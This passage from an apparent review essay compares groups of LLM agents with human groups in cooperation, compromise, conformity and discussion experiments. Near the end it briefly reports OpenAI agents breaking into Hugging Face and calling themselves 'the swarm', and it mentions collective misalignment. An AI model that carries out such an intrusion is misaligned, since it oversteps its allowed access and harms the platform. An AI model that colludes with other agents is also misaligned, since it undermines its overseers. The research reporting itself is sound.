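By text measures, the agents' games were less creative and more cohesive than the human games, and simple persona prompts did not make them match. The greater cohesion would fit what we know of agents' politeness, if they play along with one another's ideas. But text measures may exaggerate it, because agents that reuse one another's phrases can look cohesive without cooperating any better. The study also used only seven games, and the researchers call it preliminary. It can't show whether any agent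 would have taken charge, because the order of turns was copied from the human games.

### Traits in a social particle swarm

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, tested personality more directly. They placed 100 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a flat surface where distance represented social distance. At each of 500 steps, an agent moved and chose whether to cooperate with its neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 point each, and two defectors lost 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector gained 2 and the cooperator lost 2. Interactions with closer neighbours counted for more.

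Each agent's prompt gave its Big Five traits as numbers from 0 to 1. With a memory of one past encounter per neighbour, the main correlations were these:

- Agreeable agents cooperated more (0.55), had more neighbours (0.21) and moved less (−0.22).
- Extraverted agents moved more (0.58).
- Neurotic agents cooperated less (−0.23).

In an earlier experiment with people, agreeable participants also formed clusters and moved less, and extraverted ones moved more. But neurotic people often switched between cooperating and defecting, as if by trial and error, while neurotic agents switched slightly less than other agents and kept their distance.

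Agreeableness and extraversion therefore meet the second standard, and neuroticism fails it. The agreeableness result was the easiest to get, since cooperation is part of what the word means. The neuroticism failure is more informative. In an example from Hishiki and colleagues, the agent reasons that its high neuroticism makes it anxious about being exploited, so it should defect and move away. That is a sensible deduction from the label, but neurotic people didn't behave that way.

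The comparison covers only the direction of the effects, so they could still be the wrong size. Prompts can badly distort effect sizes, as hostile adjectives did for low agreeableness.

### When the averages match and the process doesn't

Some results match human averages. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024) lists several, including agents with personas that punished unfair players at their own expense, as people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared models with people in a large cooperation game. One model, selected from nine, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off, but did not consistently match people at finer levels of behaviour. Similarly, in the Lost at Sea elections, Gemini agents elected men nearly as often as people did but picked the same winner in fewer than half the groups.

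In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared 764 people with 800 Llama 3.3 70B agents in a game where moving further forward brings more food but also more danger from a predator. The players first played alone and then in pairs, and each pair went to the midpoint of its members' two choices. In both populations, the cautious partner moved forward and the bold one moved back.

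The steps differed between people and agents. People moved towards their partner more when the gap was wide, and they reciprocated their partner's moves. The agents' response to the gap was about a fifth as strong, and they did not detectably reciprocate. Cautious agents also conceded more than bold ones, the opposite of the pattern in people.

Okada and colleagues report that the standard deviation of players' chosen position when alone was 1.36 steps for people, 0.70 for agents without personas and 1.89 for agents with them. Adding personas therefore raised the spread from about half the human figure to about 40% above it. The researchers chose which personas to use and how many of each, so a better match would partly have reflected those choices.

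Groups of agents can get results similar to those of human groups while discussing the problem differently. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, compared 500 human group chats with discussions among groups of three agents. Both worked on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. In both, discussion improved on the average member's first answer more often than on the best member's. But the agents followed the majority more, settled on an answer sooner and brought up fewer of the ideas that only one member had started with. The people exchanged 28 short messages on average, and the agents exchanged between 5 and 13 longer ones.

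Models also cannot be ranked on a single scale of human-likeness. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was closest to people in language and emotion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was closest in strategy.

### The argument that agents reproduce stories about teams

One explanation for all this is that agents imitate text about groups, as *LLMs Trust Their Own* argues for bias between groups. People plausibly came to favour insiders because their ancestors depended on small bands for survival. A language model has no such dependence and no reputation, yet it favours Group Blue after one sentence assigns it to that group. It has presumably learned this from many descriptions of people who trust insiders and doubt strangers. That would also explain why the effect is weaker than in people and mostly disappears when models reason first.

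Agents stopped gathering in groups when researchers renamed a bar a library, and the neurotic agents in the swarm behaved as the word "neurotic" suggests. Deng and Mihalcea conclude that "emergent social behaviors" are properties of the models and can't simply be substituted for human social behaviors.

Imitation can't fully explain these results. One ally didn't keep the average model from conforming, even though fiction and psychology textbooks often show a lone dissenter giving others courage. A correct ally from another group even increased conformity to the model's own group, from 16.7% to 21.4%. Llama 3.1 70B could describe how subordinates talk but didn't talk that way itself. Training as an assistant, the format of the prompt and simple vote counting probably all contribute.

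### Why imitation can still matter

The reply is that a group's decision changes whether or not its members mean anything by their behaviour. Suppose seven agents vote, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

7 / (1 + 6ρ)

If ρ is 0, the group has seven independent votes. If conformity raises ρ to 0.5, it has the equivalent of 7/4, or fewer than two. The designer loses the benefit of about five agents, whatever caused the conformity.

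In the swarm, a larger example, agents with a memory of one encounter cooperated 26% of the time when their prompts included a few invented numbers describing their personalities, and 83% of the time when they had no personalities. Hishiki and colleagues think that a few distrustful agents made the rest defensive. Describing an agent as a person with ordinary traits may also make Gemini less cooperative, which they could check by setting every trait of every agent to 0.5.

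Group effects among agents can be real without a human counterpart. According to NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of agents alone can reverse what a population decides, and can even lead the group to the opposite of what each agent would choose by itself.

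In a case outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, called themselves "the swarm" and "the collective". *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites reports of strong pressure among them to conform. The agents may well have picked up the idea of a swarm from science fiction, but they still carried out the break-in.

### What each side can claim

Someone who builds teams of agents needs to know that a role or procedure improves results over a fair control, as naming a safety lead did. They don't need any of the four standards. A team that is a poor model of people may even perform better. In the card puzzle, groups of three Qwen3-14B agents finished with an average score above their best member's starting score in 49.7% of runs, compared with 18.4% for people.

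A team of agents that behaves like a human group can still perform badly. A team that matched Asch's volunteers exactly would endorse a plainly wrong answer about a third of the time. Making agents more capable can also make them less like people. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2023), agents with detailed personas reproduced a human effect in which politically like-minded groups become more accurate through discussion, but prompting the agents to reason step by step weakened the effect.

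Using a simulation to learn about people requires a higher standard. The second standard may be enough to suggest a hypothesis for a human experiment, but estimating how many people will do something requires the third. Predicting what people will do in an untested situation requires some confidence that the simulation meets the fourth, because a simulation can fit existing data for the wrong reasons. For example, a researcher who had seen only the group-label results could reasonably have trusted the models on the direction of social influence, and would then have wrongly predicted that a lone dissenter makes no difference.
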